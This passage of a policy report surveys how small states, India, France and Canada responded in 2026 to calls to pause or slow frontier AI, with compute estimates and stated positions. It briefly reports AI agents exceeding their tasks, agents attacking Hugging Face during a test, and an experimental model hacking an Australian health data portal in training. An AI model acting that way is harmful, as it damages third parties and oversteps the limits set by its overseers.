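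Ten of the Council's fifteen seats go to elected members, which in 2026 were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia had signed the Call for Control two days earlier. The search found reports of remarks at the meeting by only two of the ten. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries being "mere users" of technology from elsewhere and having to accept standards they had little part in writing.

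Pakistan is not a small state, but its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, came closer than any other elected member on record to endorsing a slower pace. Jahangir and Hendrix write in their introduction that Pakistan backed the calls to pace frontier AI. In their fuller account, Dar said that Pakistan took these calls seriously, which is weaker, and warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies could use a slowdown to control who gets the technology. Støre's favoured precedent, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, is unlikely to reassure Pakistan, which never joined it.

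The plainest promise to slow down at the meeting came from a company, Anthropic. Dario Amodei said it would slow "as much as necessary" to make sure that each technology it releases is safe, The Journal reports. His promise was about releases, and Anthropic would decide how much slowing was necessary. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that the industry must not accept too much risk merely because the benefits seemed too important to slow down.

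### The Holy See: slower adoption and a moratorium on weapons

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, takes part in UN meetings as an observer. In 2026 its officials used the terms "slower pace" and "moratorium", but not about frontier AI development.

Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told a UN meeting on 23 September that it was necessary to "embrace the concept of limits". He quoted Pope Leo XIV's defence of prudence, rigorous evaluation and at times "a slower pace in adopting AI". Angelus News' *At UN, Vatican renews push for two-state peace, cautions on AI growth* presents the speech as a call for limits on the fast pace of development. However, the Pope's sentence is about adoption, as is the Spanish version in RIIAL's *Parolin*. Hospitals and schools could adopt AI more slowly while laboratories trained models as fast as before.

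In February Monsignor Daniel Pacho of the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that states should immediately establish a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons-development* (2026). The moratorium would cover weapons that select and attack people without human control, but it would not stop anyone from training a larger general-purpose model. The Vatican's diplomats have been milder about AI in general. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero said in July that robust governance did not mean "placing limits on AI as obstacles for their own sake", according to Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for ‘robust governance’ of AI* (2026).

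The table places these governments on the scale.

| Government | What it said about halting or slowing, 2026 | Position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | Development must go at a pace that allows control; companies must be able to stop (21 September) | Supports a slower pace, in general terms |
| Finland | Named slowing as an option and preferred cooperation (21 September) | Supports testing and reporting |
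| Singapore | Halting is unrealistic (26 September) | Supports testing and reporting; rejects a halt |
| Pakistan | Takes calls for pacing seriously, but fears gatekeeping (23 September) | Close to supporting a slower pace, without endorsing it |
| Holy See | Slower adoption (23 September); moratorium on autonomous weapons only (February) | Supports testing and reporting |
| Ireland, Iceland | Nothing found beyond their signatures (21 September) | Supports testing and reporting |
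| Barbados, Belize, Saint Kitts and Nevis, DR Congo | Nothing found; asked for access or a say in the rules (September) | Has said nothing on limits |
| Slovenia, Pacific island states | Nothing found (search of early December) | Has said nothing on limits |

### The civil society call for a moratorium

On 29 September, campaigners issued a joint statement calling for an immediate global moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, which no government in the table has requested. This puts the signatories in the sixth position. More than 60 organisations and experts signed, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They work on digital rights, labour, gender and racial justice, education and the environment.

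The signatories' home countries are harder to establish. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) describes them as national, regional and international organisations, including members of the free-expression network IFEX, and individuals "from around the world". The search confirmed the home country of only one signatory, Media Rights Agenda itself, which is Nigerian. But five days before the statement, Nigeria's vice president had told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

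The signatories argue that the companies have now admitted the need to slow down, yet return to accelerated development after each warning while governments go on discussing rules. They want governments to ban development, financing and sale, and to start negotiating a binding treaty. Investors should pause their funding and disclose their exposure. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

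- Independent assessors certify models before release against internationally agreed standards, and certified models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents, failed tests and corrective action.
- Companies must look for and prevent harm to human rights and the environment, with civil and criminal liability for them and their executives.
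- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Some of these conditions would make the moratorium hard for even a sympathetic government to accept. The statement defines frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm, without a compute figure, so a regulator would need some other way to decide which models it covers. Read literally, the ban on deployment and sale would also cover models that businesses and public services already use, which would cost far more than a halt to new training runs. The first condition depends on international standards, and the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, could keep the moratorium going indefinitely by refusing to agree to them. A minister could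 then not tell voters when the ban would end, though the signatories might welcome an indefinite ban.

The search found no smaller state that supported either of two milder measures: a halt to the largest training runs for a fixed period, or a ban on AI self-improvement alone, which Aguirre's institute wanted.

### Whether small states have the least to lose

A common explanation for small states' support for limits is that a country without a frontier developer gives up little when frontier development slows. This is partly true of Norway and Finland, since neither has a company that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic.

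Both countries still want AI computing capacity. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would use a new data centre near Narvik, in northern Norway, which Nscale and Aker planned to equip with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. If each chip at least matches an H100 and runs at 35% of its peak speed, the site could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days. If the site is built as planned, a cap at that level would therefore restrict what companies could train in Norway. Finland hosts LUMI, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, which the EU chose in December 2024 as one of its first "AI factories", centres that give researchers and companies computing power for AI.

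A halt that pushed down the price of AI shares would also reduce Norway's public savings, because its sovereign wealth fund owns on average about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. The civil society signatories want investors like the fund to disclose their exposure and press companies to stop.

The explanation fits countries with the smallest AI industries less well. Belize, Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have no frontier developer and very little compute, so by this reasoning they should be the most eager for limits, but their leaders asked for access instead. They seem to be considering AI's benefits, and a country with few doctors or teachers may expect more from cheap AI than Norway does.

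Wealth may explain more. Norway can afford to buy whatever AI is on sale, so for Norwegians a slower frontier mostly means waiting longer for better products. Poorer states have reason to fear that a slowdown would leave them permanently behind, which is close to Dar's complaint about gatekeeping. But Singapore is as rich as Norway, and its foreign minister dismissed a halt. There are too few cases to test any single explanation properly. Støre's own reason was that the people building the technology had warned about it, but every other government heard the same warnings.

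Støre's general request for a manageable pace doesn't oblige Norway to turn away a data centre or sell a share. Norway's response to a proposed compute cap low enough to affect Narvik would be a much better test of how far it is prepared to go, but the search found no sign that anyone had asked Støre about one.

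## India's case that a country behind the frontier has nothing to pause

On 21 September 2026, the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control, a reporter asked officials at India's IT ministry whether their country was considering a slower pace. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they answered, so India had no reason to pause any of its research. They said the problem was with frontier models, and that India had aimed from the beginning at applications and models that work for its own people. Business Standard published the exchange, reported by the Press Trust of India news agency, in *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

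The officials spoke anonymously, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a minister's speech. They did not dismiss the danger. Indian organisations already have to report cyber incidents, and the officials said these include AI agents exceeding their tasks. They said the ministry was tightening the deadlines for these reports and specifying in more detail what they must contain. Four days earlier the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that every new technology needs regulation to protect its users. He thought AI was a harder case than nuclear power because people can more easily imagine how to make a physical technology safe.

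### What the New Delhi summit put first

India had been talking about AI this way since it hosted the fourth AI summit in February. It named the event the AI Impact Summit, whereas Britain had called its own a safety summit. CNA's *Neither feasible nor desirable* describes the summit's exhibition, which featured farm robots, drones, diagnostic tools and software for classrooms and public services. During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains.

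The summit's declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, dealt mainly with skills, access to computing and data, scientific research, energy use and economic growth. On safety, it called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied largely on voluntary measures by industry. It is not binding and contains no threshold or request to slow down. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also accepted "Frontier AI Impact Commitments" in New Delhi. They promised to share anonymised findings on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Neither promise concerns dangerous abilities, unlike the one companies made in Seoul less than two years earlier.

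The declaration is not a good guide to what India would accept now, because it came five months before the attack on Hugging Face. But India still emphasises access. On 22 September, in New York, the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, warned that AI must not create new divides. He urged countries of the Global South to use their existing platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion*.

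### The argument step by step

The officials spoke only a few sentences. With the help of the Indian analysts who defended them, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Calls for a pause target frontier models.
2. India does not build frontier models.
3. So a pause asks nothing of India.
4. If India slowed its own work anyway, it would lose the economic gains and be no safer.
5. So India should carry on.

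Most proposals target frontier models, so an Indian firm building a crop-disease detector could have ignored the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. But the civil society moratorium of 29 September would also stop the deployment and sale of frontier AI, and India buys a great deal of it. Ravi Venkatesan, founder of the Institute for Human Flourishing, an Indian research institute, told CNA that the country imports its frontier capability from foreign companies.

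A ban on sale would therefore affect India quickly. Its IT and business-process industry took in about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and foreign companies employ some 2.36 million people at 2,117 technology and operations centres there. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research says these providers' clients already expect faster work at lower cost because of AI. A halt to training alone would deprive them only of later improvements.

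### How far India is from the frontier

Any limit on India's own AI work would first affect the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time). Computing capacity accounts for 44% of that and foundation models for 19%, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). By June 2026 the mission had more than 45,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) available for shared use, about 0.26% of the world's AI compute if each one matched an H100. By July the government had approved 237 projects and allocated them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to Sweta Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. The mission supports 20 home-grown models, of which 12 are large language models and eight are small ones.

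The largest model Kumari lists has 105 billion parameters and comes from Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, but Stanford HAI's comparison of OLMo with xAI's Grok 4 implies that Grok 4 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, more than 25 times as many as Sarvam's model. Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and is well behind today's best models.

Parameters alone say little about compute, but one of the mission's newest models allows an estimate. EKA-1, from the Bengaluru company Soket, has 26 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A standard rule of thumb gives

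training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

which comes to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is an eighth of the European Union's threshold. If EKA-1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do, the true figure is lower.

The table compares this with what the mission's chips could do, again assuming that every chip matches an H100 and runs at 35% of its peak speed. The figures are rough because the pool mixes several kinds of chip.

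| What | Size | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EKA-1 | 26 billion parameters, 7.5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| All GPU hours allocated by July 2026 | 9.3 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| All the mission's chips for 90 days | 45,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Planned Jamnagar site for 90 days | 1.1 million H100-equivalents | 3 × 10^27 |

The mission has enough chips in total for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they belong to 15 providers and serve hundreds of users, so nobody could use them all to train one model. The figure of 9.3 million hours looks too low, since it would occupy the whole pool for less than nine days. It may leave out the chips set aside for model developers. The government promised Sarvam alone 4,096 H100s for six months in 2025, which would be nearly 18 million hours.

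So the officials were right that India does not build frontier models. An official told Business Standard in November that some domestic models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of leading frontier models (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*), but did not say how this was measured. A small model can score fairly close to the leading models on many written tests and still be unable to carry out the long, unsupervised tasks that have alarmed people this year.

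But India may not stay so far behind. Sarvam plans a model with a trillion parameters. If it trained such a model on as many tokens as EKA-1, using every parameter for each token, the run would take about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which a cap at 10^25 would forbid but a cap at 10^26 would allow. The Jamnagar site that the private conglomerate Reliance Industries is planning could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days if it is built in full. The government's own next purchase is much smaller. Vaishnaw said in October that the government needed an estimated 10,000 GPUs over five years and would start with a tender for 5,000, according to The New Indian Express's *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

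India's claim that it has nothing to pause is true at the level of compute that American developers now use, but less clearly true at the European threshold, and it may be out of date by 2028.

### What India would lose by slowing alone

Venkatesan's phrase "neither feasible nor desirable", which CNA put in its headline, referred to slowing the adoption of AI in India, a narrower claim than the headline suggests. He said the risk for most Indian workers was that the technology would spread too little. Restraint at home would not stop foreign firms from selling AI to Indian customers, he argued, and would only keep Indian firms and workers from sharing in the gains. Small and informal businesses would lose the most.

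This is a good argument against India slowing down by itself, because India would lose out while the models that worry people kept improving in California. It has little bearing on a worldwide halt to frontier training, because Indian farmers and clinics could keep adopting existing models. Today's models are strong enough for most of the uses on show in New Delhi, which need cheap access, support for Indian languages and people who know how to use the tools. Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, a think tank, similarly says that the more pertinent question for India and much of the Global South is how to use AI in sectors where adoption is uneven.

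The gains are also less certain than the argument implies. Ghosh calls the large-scale hiring of graduates for testing, support and basic coding "in effect, a national skilling system", and says firms now want smaller teams and fewer juniors. Singh expects the first sign of disruption to be fewer openings for young people rather than mass layoffs. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the AI training firm AI&Beyond, would let general adoption continue but slow it in areas such as hiring, credit, welfare and healthcare, where mistakes can do permanent harm. None of these analysts proposes slowing India's model developers.

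### Harm from models built elsewhere

The officials focus on what India builds, but India's exposure to frontier AI depends much more on what it uses and what can reach it over the internet. Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, says India may not be building frontier models yet but "can certainly become the victim of one" (The Free Press Journal's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*).

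This year's incidents support his argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test at another company. CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model also hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training, and Australia has no frontier developer either. Neither victim had to buy or deploy the model that attacked it. An Indian hospital or bank would be no safer just because India trains small models. Officials who count rogue agents as reportable cyber incidents presumably accept that such an attack could happen in India.

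A duty to report incidents helps after an attack, but it does not let Indian officials see what a foreign laboratory is training, and they cannot order that laboratory to stop. The government seems more concerned about foreign models inside its own systems. According to Business Standard, the government may tell critical central and state departments to avoid all frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies. That would reduce some risks, such as a foreign supplier cutting off the service or an agent misusing its access to official files, but it would not prevent attacks by agents running elsewhere.

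Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's co-founder, calls AI a "weapon system" that rogue actors could use, and wants India to speed up so that it can build its own defences. His company stands to gain from more state support, though that does not make him wrong. Defenders do need capable tools, but a halt at the frontier would also help them, because attackers would not be getting stronger models while hospitals and banks repaired their systems.

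### Whether India should want others to pause

Having nothing to pause is not a reason to oppose a pause by other countries, and if anything makes one easier to support. But it is not enough reason to support one either, since that would also depend on how dangerous frontier models are and how much India expects to gain from better ones. The officials were asked about India's pace, and in the remarks the news agency reported, they did not say whether American or Chinese developers should stop.

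In The Indian Express' *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, a lawyer and digital rights researcher starts from the same fact as the ministry but reaches a different conclusion. Because India is not at the frontier but deploys frontier models widely, the writer argues, it has a direct interest in safeguards for them, and its claims to digital sovereignty entitle it to a say in the rules. India should therefore back the Call for Control, which by the writer's count 28 countries had endorsed by about 1 October. This seems a better inference than the ministry's, though it supports testing and oversight rather than a pause. The writer also warns that hype about frontier AI should not distract India from regulating the systems people already use. The standfirst of Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), published the same week, put the case for involvement more bluntly: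 "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence" (ahimsa is the Indian principle of non-violence).

Others see little point in debating a pause because they think none will happen. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, says India should not wait for a global consensus on slowing down. He wants India to stay out of the rivalry between the United States and China and to fund basic research across many fields, which would cost far less than chasing frontier models. *The AI Revolution*, an opinion article published by NDTV, likewise calls it perhaps unrealistic to ask the world to stop and favours guardrails instead. Vembu may well be right that a pause is unlikely, but a government can favour one without expecting it to happen. India has often called for measures that the great powers were unlikely to accept, such as nuclear disarmament.

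India might even gain if others paused. Kumari suggests that slower frontier development could give it time to expand its compute, build models for local needs and strengthen security. Indian firms would still depend on foreign models and on imported chips, which American export policy can restrict. When some companies restricted access to certain models in India, Aakrit Vaish, founder of Activate, said this could push start-ups towards open-source alternatives. Some governments fear that a limit would preserve today's gap between countries. The ministry's officials did not raise this concern, and a halt that applied only at the frontier would give countries behind it a chance to catch up.

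India's statements fit two rows of the scale. It supports incident reporting, which puts it in the third position, and its officials reject a pause on Indian research. It has no recorded position on a halt elsewhere.

### The promised consultation paper

In November 2025 the IT ministry's guidelines recommended amending existing laws, and a month later the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said no separate AI law was planned. India's position on regulation changed quickly in October 2026. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, centred on safety and covering topics including deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He wanted technical measures alongside the law and said industry must take the primary responsibility.

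On 23 October he went further, saying that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" that called for a law, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*. He said people must keep control of agents, models and outcomes, and there must be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control". This resembles the shutdown clause in the Paris Call, which India had not signed, and neither is a conditional halt. Vaishnaw did not say who would have the power to stop a system. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the testing firm AiEnsured, explains in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026) that stopping an agent means blocking its tools, revoking its access and cancelling its pending jobs, and that none of this undoes what the agent has already done.

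Vaishnaw wanted any rules to be "globally aligned" and cited the nuclear industry, where countries had agreed on common principles, as a model. He presumably meant shared safety rules, because India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory. He also claimed a say for India in the rules as one of the world's top three or four AI ecosystems. That is hard to reconcile with his officials' view in September that the problem with frontier models was in other countries. India ranks third in Stanford's index of AI vibrancy, but the index reflects much besides frontier models, and a country can have many AI engineers without training any dangerous systems.

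The paper did not appear that month. In early November officials were still drafting it and leaning towards separate rules for each sector, according to Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* (MeitY is the IT ministry). The telecoms regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October show what such rules might look like. They would make operators answerable for the AI in their networks, even when they bought it from someone else, and require them to assess systems before deployment (Khaitan & Co's *Accountability By Design* (2026)). Rules of this kind apply to the Indian company that uses a model and affect a foreign developer only indirectly, through what its Indian customers demand.

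Reports conflict on how close the paper was to publication. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, published by 24 November, said the paper was being vetted internally and that ministries still had to be consulted before its public release. A day later Krishnan told reporters that it was "in the final stages" and would come out shortly (Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*). A search in early December found no sign that the ministry had published it, so nobody outside government can yet check whether it mentions frontier models or compute.

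The leaks conflict. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, with 60 days for public comment and possibly a bill in the budget session of Parliament, which normally begins around the end of January. Since Indian companies build none of these models, the requirements would fall almost entirely on foreign developers that want to sell in India. By adopting them, the government would be accepting that it has a role in regulating frontier models built elsewhere.

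Officials who spoke to NDTV described a milder approach built on existing laws, with testing standards and liability rules. They were considering a safety institute, although the government had said in July that it was already establishing one. They also expected the paper to cover computing infrastructure, but as something developers need more of, and nobody in these accounts mentioned a cap on it.

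## France and Canada: national AI capacity and calls for oversight

France and Canada each have a company that trains large general-purpose models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, so they would find it harder than India's officials to argue that they have nothing to pause. Both governments back their national company, and both signed the Paris Call. Neither has endorsed a moratorium, a compute cap or a slower pace of frontier development. The clearest French statement on the question came from a minister, who objected to slowing down.

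### What sovereign AI means in practice

AI sovereignty is a matter of degree. One government may be satisfied with a data centre on its soil, even if Microsoft owns it. Another may want a domestic owner, or a model whose developer is subject to its own courts. A stricter test is which AI systems would keep working if a foreign government ordered its companies to stop serving the country.

On 12 June 2026, Washington invoked export controls and ordered Anthropic to cut off its most powerful models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign staff. The order came in the middle of a French presidential campaign, and Médias24's *"Guerre de l'IA", "souveraineté"* collects the candidates' reactions. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe said that France controlled neither the models nor the computing power. Gabriel Attal, another former prime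 minister, compared Anthropic to the Strait of Hormuz, a passage that one country can close. Jordan Bardella of the far-right Rassemblement National wanted more support for Mistral. On 15 June, AI minister Anne Le Hénanff argued that the order would help Europe reduce its technological dependence, according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026).

A French ministry that ran a Mistral model on French servers would have kept its service that week. Running models domestically protects a country against a sudden cut-off but does not make it self-sufficient, because the servers would almost certainly contain Nvidia chips, and another American order could stop France from buying replacements.

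Canada is willing to pay more for domestic control of AI computing. In Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026), AI minister Evan Solomon says the AI Compute Access Fund covers half of a company's computing costs, or 80% if the company uses a Canadian provider. A firm with a C$100,000 bill would therefore pay C$50,000 with a foreign provider and C$20,000 with a Canadian one. A Canadian provider could charge two and a half times as much and cost the firm no more. The fund will still pay half of an American provider's bill, so Ottawa also wants its companies to have computing power regardless of who supplies it.

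A government can want both its own models and international control of frontier models because they protect it from different things. A national model protects a country against a supplier cutting off access or raising prices, but not against rogue agents running elsewhere. International testing and incident reporting address that danger. National capacity can also help a government influence the rules, since it needs people who understand large models to judge anyone's tests.

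Building a national model is compatible with supporting controls on frontier AI as long as the model stays well below the level at which the controls apply. The two aims start to conflict when a government wants its model to be among the world's best, because the controls would then cover it too.

### France's resistance to strict rules, 2023 to early 2026

France at first resisted controls to protect Mistral, a small AI company founded in spring 2023. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. Mistral lobbied for much the same thing with the help of Cédric O, a shareholder and former French digital minister.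 In December, days after negotiators reached a deal, Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

France failed to keep general-purpose models out of the EU AI Act, but the final text was less strict for Mistral than the drafts that had alarmed the company. The strictest duties apply only to models above a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Below it, developers that publish their models' weights, as Mistral often does, are exempt from some of the documentation duties. France voted for the text in February 2024.

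A year later Macron hosted the Paris summit. "We should not be afraid of innovation," he told regional newspapers, according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025). He also announced €109 billion of investment in AI over the coming years, a figure that Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* confirms. The sum consists of pledges, mostly from private and foreign investors, rather than state spending. The United Arab Emirates alone pledged €30 to 50 billion, and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield pledged €20 billion. If the investors follow through, France will host a great deal of computing power, much of it foreign-owned.

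The French government worried more about slow AI development at home than about fast development elsewhere. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Macron argued for buying European, simpler rules and more investment in AI (*Davos 2026*, World Economic Forum, 2026). In April, Le Hénanff told senators that French companies were adopting AI too slowly. Only 15% of small and medium-sized firms had built it into their production, against a target of 80% by 2030 (*L'adoption de l'IA par nos entreprises est trop lente*, Public Sénat). Two of the senators wanted a sovereign fund and a savings account devoted to AI, and none asked her to be more cautious.

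### The G7 at Évian

The G7 leaders gathered at Évian, France, the same week governments were absorbing the American order. On 17 June they met the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That day, Macron called for stronger international regulation and warned that governments could no longer ignore AI's effect on democratic societies, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026).

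Macron also announced that the G7 countries would build a platform in the coming months where "a few democracies" could discuss AI risks and define common standards. ChannelNews' *Pause IA salue la prise de conscience par le G7 des risques* (2026), citing Politico, reports this and the reaction of Pause IA, a French volunteer group that wants training of frontier models to stop until real control is possible. The group found the summit's official statements on safety very disappointing but credited the session with putting the subject back on the agenda. It urged France, which held the G7 presidency until the end of the year, to turn the talk into cooperation. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the meeting that produced the Paris Call continued these contacts. Macron pursued the standards but not the training halt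 Pause IA had asked for.

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for a coalition led by the United States, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports this second-hand, citing the broadcaster CNBC. If the report is accurate, Carney accepted American leadership five days after Washington had cut off Canadians and all other foreigners from Anthropic's best models. He had a practical reason to do so, since most frontier developers are American.

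### What France said in autumn 2026

Finance minister Roland Lescure came closest to giving a French government answer to calls to slow AI. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's appeal, he said that such calls served American companies. He said they were "coming from those at the top of the class", who wanted everyone behind them to slow down so that they could stay first. Reuters reported the remark, and CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) repeats it.

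Lescure's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not fit every proposal. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a company may use a much better model to improve its successors. This would mostly hold back the companies with the best models, and might even help Mistral. The objection is stronger against rules that cost every developer about the same, such as licences or long compulsory tests, because large companies can afford them more easily. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made a more precise complaint on the same day. He objected to Amodei's request that Washington relax antitrust law so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, and said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not set the bar and "pull up the ladder behind them". Cohere and Mistral nevertheless both signed the Paris Call, which does not slow any company's AI development.

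A search in early December found no statement by Macron for or against a pause. He addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call for Control was launched without France. It is unclear whether France joined in the following days. According to a report by the news agency AFP, published by Boursorama as *Macron appelle à redonner toute sa place à l'ONU* (2026), he asked for moratoriums on strikes against Russian and Ukrainian energy sites and on fighting in the Black Sea, but proposed more development for AI. He said states that did not want to become "vassals" of either great power should pool their computing power and investment to jointly build an open-source frontier model.

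The coalition would need a very large share of its members' chips, since a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy more than 40% of Europe's estimated stock of AI computing power. Macron's idea resembles *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which a group including Yoshua Bengio and CeSIA had already published in November 2025, though there is no evidence that he drew on it. The paper also called on countries to pool infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

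On 25 September, in a speech at the Élysée before Pope Leo XIV, Macron called for an international organisation on AI. He argued that the strongest models must not end up in the hands of a few who would decide for all humanity, and that progress must not lead people to lose control, as quoted in Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). The remedies for these two dangers conflict. An open frontier model would spread power more widely, but nobody could withdraw it if it proved dangerous. An international organisation could test such a model before its release, which may be how Macron would reconcile the two proposals, but he did not say so in the reported remarks.

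In his 9 November post about the Paris Call, reproduced in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), Macron said that France must anticipate and control the risks of its technologies as it develops them. This fairly summarizes the policy, which is to continue development alongside safety work.

France supports testing and reporting, and its finance minister opposes slowing AI development. This position may not last long, because Macron leaves office in May 2027. Noovo Info reports that Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing candidate, praised Macron's call for a world authority. The Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, wants a public agency to test AI systems before they go on sale, as the medicines agency does with drugs. Neither proposal includes a pause.

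### Canada: compute, partners and a stability board

Canada had also turned its AI policy towards growth. When Solomon became its first AI minister in 2025, he said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. The previous parliament had ended before passing an AI bill, and he did not reintroduce the bill unchanged.

The Canadian government had already set aside C$2 billion for computing power in its 2024 budget. The resulting strategy offered up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres and up to C$300 million for the Access Fund. The government also promised Cohere up to C$240 million in support. The November 2025 budget provided a further C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, most of it from money the government had already reserved. These are public funds, so they are not comparable with France's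 €109 billion, but Canada's programme is still modest.

At Davos in January 2026, Carney urged middle powers to act together, saying that a country that is not at the table is on the menu. He said that cooperation among democracies on AI would spare them a choice "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the companies that run the largest data centres). BetaKit reports that one adviser at a closed meeting in Ottawa in June thought little meaningful action had followed the speech.

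Ottawa had by then made several cautious agreements on AI. In February it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to reduce dependence on outside suppliers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, later said the partnership was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, dated 14 March, the two countries agreed to explore Norwegian membership of the alliance, wider access to computing power, and joint work on frontier models with safety as "a foundational design principle". Carney and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed on similar language on 14 April. According to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), they also noted an agreement between Canada's export credit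 agency and Nokia to support AI gigafactories, the EU's name for very large AI data centres.

All three governments were among the signatories when the Call for Control came out five months later. They saw no contradiction in exploring their own frontier models while asking for stronger oversight of such models, and nothing in the Call would stop them from doing both.

In mid-September, Carney proposed his own oversight body, a "technology stability board". It would be modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries set up after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB cannot bind its members, who agree on standards, write them into national law and review one another's progress. Each year it also lists banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board that worked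 the same way could list the models that need additional testing, but it would leave enforcement to each government and could not stop a training run.

One considerable attraction of the precedent is that the United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board. Solomon said on 22 September that the new board would evaluate models before release to see whether they did what their makers intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 10 November he was still describing it as a proposal. If the board could block a release, it would come close to a conditional halt, but he has not said it would have that power.

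### Solomon's answers on slowing down

In public, Solomon has treated the danger as real and responded with testing and research. On 9 September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, he said that the dangers had both regulatory and technical solutions (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*). A week later he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously."

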